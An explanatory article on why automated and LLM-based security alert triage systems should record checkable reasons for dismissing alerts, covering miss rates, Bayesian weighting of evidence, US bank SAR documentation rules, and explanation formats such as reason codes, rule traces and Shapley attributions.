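# Explaining why an AI triage system dismissed an alert

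## Alert triage and the difference between a verdict and a reason

Alert triage is a security team's first decision about a warning from its monitoring software. The team either escalates the warning for investigation or dismisses it as needing no action. Far more warnings arrive than people can read, so organisations leave part of the sorting to software, which now includes systems that use a large language model to look for evidence before deciding. When such a system dismisses a warning, often nobody else looks at it. Anyone who later wants to check whether the dismissal was sound has to rely on the record the system left, which is of very little use if it contains only the word "closed".

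### How an alert arises and who handles it

Computers and network devices log events such as a program starting, a user signing in, or one machine connecting to another. Security teams run detection rules over these logs. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule as a standing query, a pattern over the fields of a log record that software tests against every record in the stream. A record that fits the pattern raises an alert, which joins an analyst's queue. One of the paper's examples looks for certutil, a Windows program, running with the option that encodes a file. Attackers can use that option when they smuggle data out, but administrators can also use it for ordinary reasons, and the rule includes a note that legitimate use will trigger it too.

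A security operations centre (SOC) works through the queue, typically with a team of two to ten people (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*). Their main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which they use to search logs. They also have playbooks, which are written procedures for dealing with an alarm and for knowing whom to contact in a breach. The SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied also keeps an asset database, where analysts can look up a device's role, network segment and owner.

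SOCs usually divide their analysts into tiers. Tier-1 analysts, who tend to be junior, see each alert first and sort it into what Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, call "interesting" and "not interesting". They consider whether the alert is relevant to the organisation, whether other alerts surround it, how the affected machine has been behaving, and whether anything suggests that an attack succeeded. These checks have no agreed order, and much of the method is tacit and varies between analysts. Interesting alerts go to tier-2 and tier-3 analysts, who investigate further, inform the customer if there is one, and may act to limit the damage.

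If the escalated alert turns out to be an attack, the investigation can take weeks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 227 successful attacks on a research computing centre at the University of Illinois. Among the reports that named the analysts involved, 65% listed two or more. For the 28 attacks with usable dates, the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

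A closed alert may get no later review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, so an attack behind it can continue. The record that remains depends on the product. On its help page *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections*, the security vendor WithSecure lists two ways its system automatically closes a detection. A detection that matches a suppression rule stays visible for audit. For one that matches an earlier false positive, the page states that "No further monitoring is performed."

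### How many alerts are attacks

Few organisations publish their alert logs, so the Illinois data is unusually valuable. Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from the centre's network monitor. The monitor raised about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 24,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022, when its rules were better tuned. An automatic blocking system handled 44.9% of the later alerts, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for a SOC of nine people.

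The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause. Benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched activity that turned out to be legitimate, made up 49%. Failed attacks caused 27% of the alerts, and successful attacks caused 1,114, or 0.01%. The researchers could not confidently determine a cause for the remaining 24%.

The 0.01% figure counts alerts rather than attacks. Those 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, one of which (a break-in to a database server) produced 1,101 of them. The figure also excludes failed attempts, so the rest of the queue was not all benign, and the undetermined quarter may contain attacks that the SOC missed. The centre runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, and the data cover only network alerts, so other SOCs will have a different mix. *SherAgent* (2026), for instance, describes a SOC whose alerts come mostly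 from cloud systems. It receives thousands of raw alerts a day, and hundreds still need manual investigation after filtering. Attacks are probably a tiny minority of alerts at other SOCs too.

### Detector errors and benign triggers

Analysts often use "false positive" for any alert that needs no action, which covers two different situations. In a detector error, the rule or the data is wrong and the alert should not have fired. In a benign trigger, the detector worked as intended. Yang and colleagues give the example of an alert about a weak encryption key on a server. The key is weak, but the SOC can ignore the alert because it knows that the server will soon be retired and has no connection to the public network.

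*99% False Positives*, an interview and survey study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, found that practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. Some products build in this distinction. Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, requires analysts to classify an incident when they close it, and lists "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected" separately from false positives due to incorrect alert logic or incorrect data. The terms are still used inconsistently, though. Moosmann and colleagues remark that even a definition of a false alarm is hard to agree on, and their table labels a routine security scan a "false positive", whereas Yang and colleagues would call it a benign trigger.

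The distinction matters for explanation because the two cases need different evidence. The rule and the log record are often enough to show a detector error. Showing a benign trigger requires facts about the organisation that the alert does not contain, and these can be surprisingly hard to get. Yang and colleagues worked through the alert categories with two of the centre's analysts, compiled lists of known addresses, and put questions to users and administrators. They still could not immediately account for 384 internal addresses behind scanning alerts. Some proved to be web crawlers, or scanners that other units of the institution had set up without properly telling the SOC. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC was using to test the blocking system.

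### Three kinds of system that dismiss alerts

The oldest approach is the fixed rule, in which a person decides in advance which alerts to close. In Sentinel, an analyst can write an automation rule that closes every incident meeting certain conditions and records a closing reason and a comment for each. By default the rule expires after 24 hours, which Microsoft says reduces the chance of missing a real attack. An exclusion is a condition inside the detection rule itself. It stops the alert from appearing, so there is no closed alert to review. In an example from Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus kept setting off a rule that detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks, so the rule's maintainer excluded all activity by machine accounts.

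Trained classifiers replace the handwritten condition with a model that engineers fit to past data. The model may score an alert by how far it departs from normal activity, or group it with similar earlier ones. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples, which must come from the organisation where it will run. Tsegai and colleagues point out that these designs all analyse alerts by a fixed procedure, so they cannot gather more evidence when what is available is not enough to settle a case.

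A triage agent is a language model with access to search tools, and each result can influence its next query. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, an agent starts from a single alert. It can retrieve other alerts from the same machine, search for events involving a given address or user name, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns, and consult an inventory of machines. It then decides whether to dismiss or escalate the alert and writes a justification. An analyst can read that justification and overrule the decision, which is why Tsegai and colleagues use language models. But language models write fluent prose easily, so a fluent justification does not establish that the agent gathered enough evidence.

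### Measuring the verdicts

Triage is a yes-or-no decision, so every alert ends up in one of four groups. Treat "attack" as the positive class. True positives (TP) are attacks that the system escalated, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that it dismissed. True negatives (TN) are harmless alerts that it dismissed, and false positives (FP), in this statistical sense, are harmless alerts that it escalated. Tsegai and colleagues use three ratios of these counts that matter here:

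- the missed-attack rate, FN/(TP+FN), which is the fraction of attack alerts that the system dismissed;
- the share of dismissals that are correct, TN/(TN+FN), which statisticians call the negative predictive value;
- the share of alerts sent to people, (TP+FP)/Total.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 100 of them come from attacks. The system dismisses 9,000 alerts, including 40 of those 100.

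| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 60 (TP) | 40 (FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 940 (FP) | 8,960 (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

In one day, the system correctly dismissed 8,960 of the 9,000 alerts it dismissed (99.56%), but it missed 40 of the 100 attacks (40%). It also cut the analysts' reading to 10% of the alerts. A manager who saw only the 99.56% and 10% figures would probably be pleased. A 40% miss rate is plausible, since the best of the five existing agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40.4% of attack alerts.

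The percentage is high almost entirely because attacks are rare. A system that dismissed all 10,000 alerts unread would be correct 99% of the time and miss every attack. Spot checks can miss attacks for the same reason. A reviewer who drew 100 of the 9,000 dismissals at random would have about a 64% chance of finding no attack among them, and might well report that the system was working.

The missed-attack rate is also hard to compute in practice, because it requires knowing which dismissed alerts were attacks. Researchers can label the alerts in a benchmark beforehand. A working SOC mostly can't get this information, because the attacks it missed are among the alerts it closed and did not look at again.

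### One alert, with and without a reason

Aggregate rates don't show whether a particular dismissal was right. To judge that, a reviewer needs the reasons for the dismissal. A real case, which Moosmann and colleagues took from a European SOC's records for an exercise with its analysts, shows what such reasons look like.

Over four hours, 2,034 logged events from one internal address produced 15 alerts for port scanning. Port scanning means trying many of a computer's ports, the numbered entry points through which it offers services, to see which ones respond. Attackers do this to find a way in, and defenders do it to find weaknesses before attackers can. In this case, the source was a server running a scheduled scan with Nessus, a vulnerability scanner. The firewall had let the traffic through, and the asset database recorded the server's role. Moosmann and colleagues rate the case as trivial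 for an analyst who has that context and as needing further analysis for one who does not.

An analyst also could not safely close such alerts by habit. In the database break-in at the Illinois centre, the first alert fired because an internal server was scanning other machines. The attacker had got into that server two minutes earlier.

Suppose a triage system dismisses the 15 alerts and records "false positive, closed". That is a verdict. It happens to be right, but a second analyst who wanted to confirm it would have to redo the investigation. A reason for the same dismissal might be that the source address belongs to the Nessus server, that the asset database lists that server as a vulnerability scanner, and that the alerts fall within the hours of a scheduled scan. The second analyst can check each of these statements, and any of them could turn out to be false. The address might have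 passed to another machine, or the activity might have started well outside the scheduled hours. Even if all three are true, an intruder could conceivably have taken over the scanner, but the analyst now knows what evidence supports the dismissal and which possibilities that evidence doesn't rule out.

Making the verdict longer would not turn it into a reason. When Moosmann and colleagues graded analysts' explanations, they ruled out "everything is normal" as a ground for calling an alert false, because calling it false already implies that. "No other suspicious activity found" is a little better, but it reports only that a search found no signs of attack, and the system may have searched in the wrong place. The database entry and the scan schedule are affirmative benign evidence because they give a legitimate explanation for the activity.

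People who call an explanation "good" may mean that it is correct, faithful, checkable or useful, and an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others. It is correct if it names the real cause of the alert, in this case the scheduled scan. It is faithful if it states what determined the system's verdict. If a system closes every port-scanning alert from an internal address and then adds a sentence about the asset database, its explanation is correct but not faithful. An explanation is checkable if another person can find the records it cites and see whether they support it. It is useful if it helps its reader with the task at hand. A tier-1 analyst may need to confirm the closure, and the engineer who maintains the rule may need to stop the same 15 alerts from coming back after the next scan.

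## Why a dismissal needs a reason

When a triage system escalates an alert, an analyst looks at the evidence. If the alert is harmless, the analyst closes it, and the team learns that the system should have dismissed it. But usually nobody sees a dismissed alert, so if an attack caused it, the SOC may learn of the mistake only when a later alert exposes the attack or somebody notices the damage.

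Needless escalations and missed attacks both do harm, but only needless escalations reliably lead to a correction, because analysts quickly notice the wasted time and complain. A team that tunes its system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it dismiss more alerts. If the team also trains a classifier on past closures, each missed attack enters the training data as an example of harmless activity. To find missed attacks, somebody has to review closed alerts, which is hard to do at any scale unless the system recorded what it relied on.

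One wrong dismissal doesn't always hide an attack, because an attack can produce many alerts. The database break-in at the Illinois centre produced 1,101, and a system that dismissed 40% of them at random would still have escalated about 660. But a system's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it dismisses scans from internal servers because these scans are usually routine, it will probably dismiss all of them, including those from a server that an attacker controls.

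Tsegai and colleagues built this asymmetry into a triage agent. Because a dismissal ends an alert's path through triage, their agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The existing designs they tested did not consistently investigate harder before dismissing an alert.

A SOC gets little feedback on whether its dismissals were right, which makes it hard to trust a triage system on accuracy alone. Doctors can rely on blood tests whose chemistry few of them could explain because patients' later health shows how often a test was wrong. A SOC has to estimate accuracy from test data or old alerts, and the estimate can go out of date when the network changes or attackers try something new. Accuracy without reasons may well be enough where a miss would do little harm, or where the team can regularly stage attacks of the relevant kind and count how many the system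 dismisses.

### What people can do with a reason

The most immediate benefit is that review takes less effort. In the port-scanning case, a reviewer with the full reason only has to compare two records with the alerts, instead of repeating the work that the system was supposed to save.

A reason also shows when to reopen a case. Suppose the team retires the Nessus server in March and gives its address to an employee's laptop, but nobody updates the asset database until May. Any dismissal in between that relied on the old entry now lacks support. If each dismissal record cites the database entry it relied on, a short query will find those dismissals, and software could run that query whenever someone edits an entry. A record with only the words "false positive, closed" would give the team nothing to search for, and a fluent paragraph might not help much either unless the system also stored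 the reference in machine-readable form. Exclusions in detection rules can also outlive the circumstances that justified them.

Engineers can use the reasons for dismissals to fix a noisy detection rule. If the system dismissed 300 port-scanning alerts in a month because the source was the registered scanner, the engineer can exempt that one address during its scheduled hours. If it dismissed them because a faulty log feed had mixed up the addresses, the feed needs fixing and the rule should stay as it is. An engineer who knows only that 300 alerts were dismissed might exempt all internal addresses, which would also stop the rule from catching a compromised internal server.

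The last use of a recorded reason is accountability after an incident. Investigators will want to know why the system closed an alert that came from the attack. The asset database may have been wrong, the system may have misread a correct entry, or the SOC's own policy may have allowed closure on thin evidence. Different people are responsible in each case, and each needs a very different remedy. The reason has to be recorded at the time of the dismissal, ideally with a copy of the evidence, because the database may have changed by the time anyone asks.

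### How much a reason is worth

Two dismissals can both come with true, checkable reasons and still differ greatly in how well those reasons support them. Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. It gives the chance that an alert comes from an attack once some evidence E has come in:

P(attack | E) = P(E | attack) × P(attack) / [P(E | attack) × P(attack) + P(E | benign) × P(benign)]

In other words, take all the alerts that would show this evidence and ask what fraction of them come from attacks.

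The numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 alerts come from attacks, so the chance that an alert comes from an attack is 1% before any investigation. Suppose a search for related suspicious activity finds nothing for 70% of attack alerts and 90% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the source address matches a registered scanner for 1% of attack alerts and 50% of harmless ones.

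| Evidence | Attack alerts showing it (of 100) | Harmless alerts showing it (of 9,900) | Chance of attack given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty search | 70 | 8,910 | 0.78% |
| Match with a registered scanner | 1 | 4,950 | 0.02% |

The empty search barely lowers the odds of an attack, because most attacks produce one and so do most harmless alerts. Each finding multiplies the odds by its probability in an attack divided by its probability in a harmless alert. That ratio is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for the empty search and 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, for the scanner match. If the searches were independent, it would take about 16 empty ones to lower the odds as much as one scanner match does. But they often aren't independent. If the agent has the wrong machine name, or the machine stopped sending logs, every search comes back empty for the same reason. Tsegai and colleagues nonetheless found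 that agents often treated an empty result as support for closing an alert.

Affirmative evidence, such as "the user signed in with the correct password", can also be weak, because an attacker who has stolen the password would produce it too. A reason is strong only if attacks rarely produce the same evidence.

Whether 0.78% is low enough to justify a dismissal depends on what the mistakes cost. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for this. Let p be the chance of an attack, C_FN the cost of a missed attack and C_FP the cost of a needless escalation. Dismissing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is at least as cheap when

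p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Chowdhury and Tanvir set the cost of a missed attack at 10 times that of a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 9.1%. An alert with a 1% chance of being an attack is then below the threshold before any search. But a ratio of 10 seems far too low for an alert that might reveal a serious break-in, since a break-in can take weeks to investigate. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the system should dismiss the alert that matches the scanner and escalate the one whose only evidence for dismissal is an empty search. Both decisions stay the same for any ratio between about 130 and 4,950.

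A SOC won't have good estimates of most of these probabilities, but it can still rank its usual reasons for dismissing alerts by how often a real attack would produce the same evidence. This ranking is enough to decide which dismissals to review again.

### Reviewing a random sample instead

A SOC could have analysts fully re-investigate a random sample of dismissals instead of requiring reasons. This is simple and doesn't depend on the system's own account of what it did. But, as with the earlier spot check of 100 dismissals, the sample may well contain no missed attack.

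In that example, 40 of the 9,000 dismissals came from attacks. If analysts draw 200 dismissals at random, each missed attack has a 1 in 45 chance of being in the sample. The sample will contain 0.9 missed attacks on average, and the chance that it contains none is roughly (44/45)^40, or about 41%.

Now suppose the system recorded its reasons, and 1,000 of the dismissals, including 30 of the 40 missed attacks, rest on a single weak reason, such as an empty search. If analysts again re-investigate 200 alerts but draw them all from this group, each of the 30 attacks has a 1 in 5 chance of being selected. The chance of missing all 30 is roughly (4/5)^30, or about 0.1%, and on average the analysts find six.

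The result depends heavily on the assumption that missed attacks cluster under weak reasons. If the 40 were spread evenly over the 9,000 dismissals, only four or five would fall in the group of 1,000, and choosing that group would be no better than a random choice. Some clustering seems likely, because a weak reason is one that many attacks could also satisfy, but each SOC would have to check this on its own alerts.

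Reasons help even a random review if they make it faster. Suppose that checking a stated reason takes a fifth as long as repeating the investigation (again an invented figure). Analysts could then review 1,000 randomly chosen dismissals in the time that 200 took before, and the chance of finding no missed attack would drop from 41% to about 1%. This assumes that they would recognise a missed attack from the quicker check, which is doubtful if the stated reason is misleading.

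Random sampling is still the better way to estimate the overall error rate. The analysts who looked only at the weak group would find attacks in about 3% of their sample. Applying that rate to all 9,000 dismissals would give an estimate of 270 missed attacks, nearly seven times the true number. A random sample avoids this bias, but 200 alerts are too few for a precise estimate. Even if none of the 200 were attacks, the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, or some 134 missed attacks. Reviewing 200 alerts a day over 30 similar days would find about 27 missed attacks, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 40% either way.

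A random sample also includes dismissals whose reasons look strong, which analysts would otherwise have little cause to open. So it makes sense to spend most review time on dismissals with weak reasons and reserve a fixed share for a random sample.

### Rationalisations and imitation

A stated reason may be a rationalisation that the system produced after reaching its verdict on other grounds. This is a real worry with language models because they write fluent prose so easily.

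How much a rationalisation matters depends on what people use it for. A reviewer who opens the cited database entry can learn whether this particular dismissal has good support, whatever led the system to it. But if the system closes every internal scan regardless of what the asset database contains, an engineer may spend a week improving the database without changing any verdicts. Analysts who have read a hundred well-supported dismissals won't expect the system to close the next scan when it comes from a server with no entry. Developers can test for a rationalisation, for instance by removing the cited evidence and seeing whether the verdict changes.

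The damage is greater when readers don't check. Chowdhury and Tanvir, summarising earlier research, warn that explanations can make people trust a model too much even when its predictions are unreliable. Their experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in a SOC, because they simulated analysts' decisions with fixed thresholds rather than observing real analysts. Still, the warning supports giving reasons that cite specific records, which a reader can check in a minute or two. If the system says only that the activity looks routine, the reader has little choice but to believe it or investigate the alert from scratch.

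Attackers create a different problem, because a true and sincerely stated reason can still lead to the wrong verdict. An intruder who learns that the SOC dismisses scans from the Nessus server during scheduled hours has a strong motive to take over that server and wait for the next scan. In the example above, only 1% of attack alerts matched a registered scanner. If attackers exploited the rule and raised that figure to 25%, the chance of an attack after a match would rise from 0.02% to 0.5%, and the match would be only slightly better evidence for dismissal than an empty search.

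Leaving reasons unrecorded would not prevent this. A system that closes scanner traffic without explanation follows the same pattern, and an intruder can discover it by trying things and watching what gets a response. The SOC would also find it harder to see a sudden rise in dismissals on one ground. A better defence is to restrict who can read the reasons and to prefer evidence that an intruder on the machine cannot easily produce. A scan schedule that another team keeps on another system is better evidence than the name of the running program, which the intruder can choose. The SOC can also ask for two independent records before it dismisses alerts from powerful machines such as scanners.

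### The cost of reasons and the rule for US banks

Reasons take time to write and read, an objection that US bank regulators have found persuasive in a similar setting. Banks use software to monitor customers' transactions, and staff investigate the alerts and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A bank must file, for example, if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more may involve money laundering. A decision not to file resembles a dismissal in that the authorities never receive the case, but it normally comes later than triage, after a person has investigated.

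The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the banking agencies set common standards for examiners, had earlier said in its manual that it expected banks to record their reasons. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* states that "Banks should document SAR decisions, including the specific reason for filing or not filing". The council left the form of the record open because banks use different systems and the facts of each case differ. It also told examiners to focus on whether a bank has an effective process, and not to criticise a bank that followed an established process but failed to file a SAR, unless the failure was significant or there was evidence of bad faith.

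An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, says that documenting decisions not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) became "a de facto expectation over time". Examiners could enforce this expectation through the examination procedures, under which, according to Wipfli's *New SAR guidance*, they sample decisions to file or not file and assess whether the documentation is adequate.

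On 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four banking agencies said in a set of answers to frequently asked questions that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. They wrote that there is "no requirement or expectation" to do so under the Bank Secrecy Act (the main US law against money laundering) or its regulations, and that FinCEN had previously encouraged the practice without requiring it. If a bank chooses to keep a record, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complex investigation may call for more. The agencies presented this as a clarification that left the law unchanged, but it changed practice for banks whose examiners had been asking for the records.

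The motive was cost. A few weeks before the answers were issued, Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley had acknowledged the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation," according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. In its press release on the answers, FinCEN (2025) quoted him on moving compliance resources from low-value activity to the most significant threats. The agencies' answers don't include figures for what the documentation had cost or how many wrong decisions it had helped find.

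The examination manual now contains both positions. A notice at the top of its SAR section refers examiners to the 2025 answers as the most current guidance on documenting decisions not to file, but the older sentence remains further down. The council revised that section on 27 February 2026, but for the unrelated purpose of removing references to reputation risk (Orrick, *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council removes reputation risk from BSA/AML manual*, 2026).

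On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed a new rule for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the SAR answers among the steps that led up to the proposal. Under the proposed rule, a bank that has properly set up its programme would generally face enforcement only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The overhaul was still a proposal on 23 October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

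Under the proposal, FinCEN's director would also consider, when deciding on enforcement, whether a bank uses tools such as artificial intelligence that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. A bank that relied on software to close alerts would presumably need some evidence that the closures were sound. The proposal keeps independent testing of the programme, and testers would find recorded reasons useful even if no rule required them.

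The regulators' argument applies only partly to security triage. A bank employee who decides not to file has to write the explanation by hand, while a triage agent has already retrieved the records it needs to cite and can store references to them with little extra work. In a SOC, it takes more work to gather better evidence before a dismissal and to escalate alerts when that evidence is missing. A software dismissal also involves less human judgement. At a bank, a person normally investigates before the decision not to file and may be able to explain it later, but the record may be all that remains of an automated closure.

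The advice to match the length of the record to the case still applies. For a scheduled Nessus scan, one line citing the asset entry and the schedule is enough. An unexplained sign-in to a database server at night needs a fuller account, including which explanations the system looked for and could not confirm.

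## The forms an explanation can take

A triage system could record why it dismissed the Nessus scan alert as a code from a list, a set of numbers, or a paragraph that cites log entries. Each form keeps some facts and drops others, which determines what a reviewer can check later. The examples below apply each form to the same alert, using invented details, scores and record numbers. In them, the scanner's address is 10.20.4.15 and the scan runs every Tuesday from 01:00 to 05:00.

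### Reason codes

A reason code is a dismissal reason that an analyst or a system picks from a fixed list. In Sentinel, the code for this alert would be "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected". According to Microsoft's announcement of the current, longer list, analysts could previously mark a closed incident only as a true or a false positive. Neither label fits a scheduled scan well. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* include a similar category, "benign true positive", and give a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) as an example.

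Codes are quick to choose and easy to count, which helps an engineer find the rules that mostly match legitimate activity. But the same code covers a scheduled scan, a penetration test and an administrator's script. A reviewer who sees only the code can't tell which of these the system attributed the alert to, or which record it relied on.

Codes can be more specific than this. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a standard for stating whether a known software flaw affects a particular product. A "not affected" statement is similar to a dismissal because it means customers don't need to act on a warning. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines five justifications for such a statement.

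| Justification | What it claims | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| `Component_not_present` | The product doesn't contain the vulnerable component | A product with no Java code can't have the Log4j flaw |
| `Vulnerable_code_not_present` | The component is there, but the flawed code is not | The compiler removed the relevant function |
| `Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The flawed code is there, but the product never runs it | A program uses the OpenSSL library only for random numbers, so it never runs the code with the Heartbleed flaw |
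| `Vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | The product uses the code, but an attacker can't control it to exploit the flaw | The ports that an attack needs are disabled, and the user can't enable them |
| `Inline_mitigations_already_exist` | A built-in protection blocks the attack, and neither attackers nor users can turn it off | The port is open, but a built-in firewall prevents access to it |

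Each code names a fact that would have to be true, so a reader knows what to test, but it doesn't supply the evidence. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) lets a supplier give one of the five codes without adding anything else. A supplier that gives none must explain in free text why the flaw doesn't affect the product. The 2022 guidance describes the codes as assertions, which customers may accept or reject.

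Some of these assertions are much harder to verify than others. Alrich (2023), who took part in the working group behind the guidance, points out that the last three codes in the table require the supplier to prove a negative. To show that a product never runs a piece of code, for example, an engineer has to rule out every route to it, including routes an attacker might force. But anyone with an accurate list of the product's parts can check whether it contains a component. DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, tells its users to work through the five codes in table order because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify.

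Distinctions between codes can also disappear when one program passes the codes to another. DefectDojo, which collects the findings of security scanners, converts the middle three VEX codes into one "false positive" flag. It gives `Component_not_present` the same status as a statement with no justification. The program copies the original justification into the finding's description, so a reviewer can recover it, but a manager who counts status flags would miss the difference.

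CISA has since moved the *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) Status Justification Document* (2022) to its archive of material that may not reflect current policy, but the approach is still useful for security alerts. A SOC could replace "expected activity" with codes such as "registered scanner within its schedule" or "approved penetration test", each pointing to a record that should exist.

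GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, has a shorter list of dismissal reasons for alerts from code scanning, its feature for finding flaws in source code. *About filtering security overview* lists three: "false positive", "used in tests" and "won't fix". *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) announced a fourth, "mitigated", for a vulnerability that remains in the code while an external control, such as a network policy, reduces the risk.

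"Won't fix" records a decision not to act on a finding that may be accurate. Dependabot, GitHub's service for alerts about vulnerable packages, lets developers choose "no bandwidth to fix this" as a reason. A SOC needs a similar code for alerts it closed because nobody had time to look at them. Without one, analysts will probably file these alerts under "false positive".

According to GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts*, the same code won't raise an alert again after it has been dismissed, and somebody has to reopen the alert by hand if the dismissal was wrong. A developer can also dismiss a whole filtered list of alerts at once, giving one reason for all of them. A comment is optional unless the organisation turns on the process described in GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning* (2025), which requires the developer to explain the request and a second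 person to approve it. Even a compulsory comment may add nothing. A sample request in GitHub's developer documentation has "won't fix" as the reason and "Won't fix" as the comment. The sample is only a placeholder, but a busy developer could easily submit the same thing.

Language models are also worse at picking the right code than at reaching the right verdict. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of cooperating triage agents on alerts from working SOCs; four of the paper's seven authors work for a security vendor. The agents scored 0.86 on identifying alerts that needed no action, but 0.69 on choosing among four categories of dismissal. Both are F1 scores, which combine how many of the system's labels are correct with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. Choosing among four options is harder than making a yes-or-no decision, but an engineer who tunes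 detection rules by counting these codes will still be working from less reliable data than the verdicts.

Three of the four categories match the non-attack closing reasons in Sentinel. The fourth, "undetermined", is for insufficient evidence and also counts as a dismissal. It is unsuitable for a system whose dismissals nobody reviews, because missing evidence is a reason to escalate an alert.

### Rule traces

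When a fixed rule closes an alert, the system can simply show the rule and the values that satisfied it. Microsoft's automation rules in Sentinel work on conditions of this kind. A trace for the scanner alert might look like this:

| Condition in the rule | Value in the alert | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert type is port scanning | Port scanning | Yes |
| Source address is 10.20.4.15 | 10.20.4.15 | Yes |
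| Day is Tuesday, time is 01:00–05:00 | Tuesday, 01:03–04:58 | Yes |

This trace is faithful because the conditions it lists are the ones that closed the alert. A reviewer who reruns the rule on the same data should get the same result. The trace also shows how broad the rule is. When an analyst creates an exception from an incident, Microsoft Sentinel suggests the relevant addresses and lets the analyst widen a condition from one address to a subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses. If the second condition were "source address is in 10.20.4.0/24", the reviewer would see that any of 256 addresses could have satisfied it.

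The trace doesn't show why anyone trusted 10.20.4.15. If the address has since been reassigned to another machine, the trace looks the same and every line is still accurate. To judge the rule, the reviewer needs to know who wrote it, when, and what they had established about the address at the time.

A vague trace is much less useful. In WithSecure's product, the label "Auto Accepted Behavior" means that a suppression rule closed the detection. The user still has to find the rule and work out which of its conditions matched, which can take some effort if the rule contains wildcards, since these match many values.

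### Feature attribution

A trained classifier usually combines many features (the alert properties it takes as input) into a score rather than applying a short list of conditions. Feature attribution divides that score among the features. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors.

Suppose a classifier uses two features of the scanner alert: the source is a registered scanner, and the activity took place outside working hours. It produces an attack score between 0 and 1, and the system escalates any alert that scores 0.20 or more.

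| Features the classifier takes into account | Attack score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Registered scanner only | 0.06 |
| Outside working hours only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.08 |

The actual alert has both features, so it scores 0.08 and the system dismisses it. The attribution has to explain the drop from 0.30 to 0.08, but each feature's effect depends on whether the other has already been included. Working hours add 0.10 to the score of an unknown machine (0.40 − 0.30) but only 0.02 to that of a registered scanner (0.08 − 0.06). The Shapley value therefore averages each feature's effect over every possible order of adding them.

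| Order | Effect of registered scanner | Effect of outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner first, then hours | 0.06 − 0.30 = −0.24 | 0.08 − 0.06 = +0.02 |
| Hours first, then scanner | 0.08 − 0.40 = −0.32 | 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 |
| Average | −0.28 | +0.06 |

In general, let n be the number of features and v(S) the score when the classifier takes only the features in the set S into account. The Shapley value of feature i is

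φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

The explanation for the scanner alert would then read: starting score 0.30, registered scanner −0.28, outside working hours +0.06, final score 0.08. The contributions always add up to the difference between the starting and final scores, here −0.22. A reviewer learns that the alert was dismissed mainly because the scanner was registered, and that the hour slightly raised the score. The second fact is useful because this scan was supposed to run at night, so a better classifier would compare the time with the scan schedule instead of office hours.

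But the reviewer can't tell from these numbers whether the registration is correct. An out-of-date database entry would produce the same −0.28. The average also doesn't show how the features interact, since +0.06 isn't the effect of working hours on either kind of machine.

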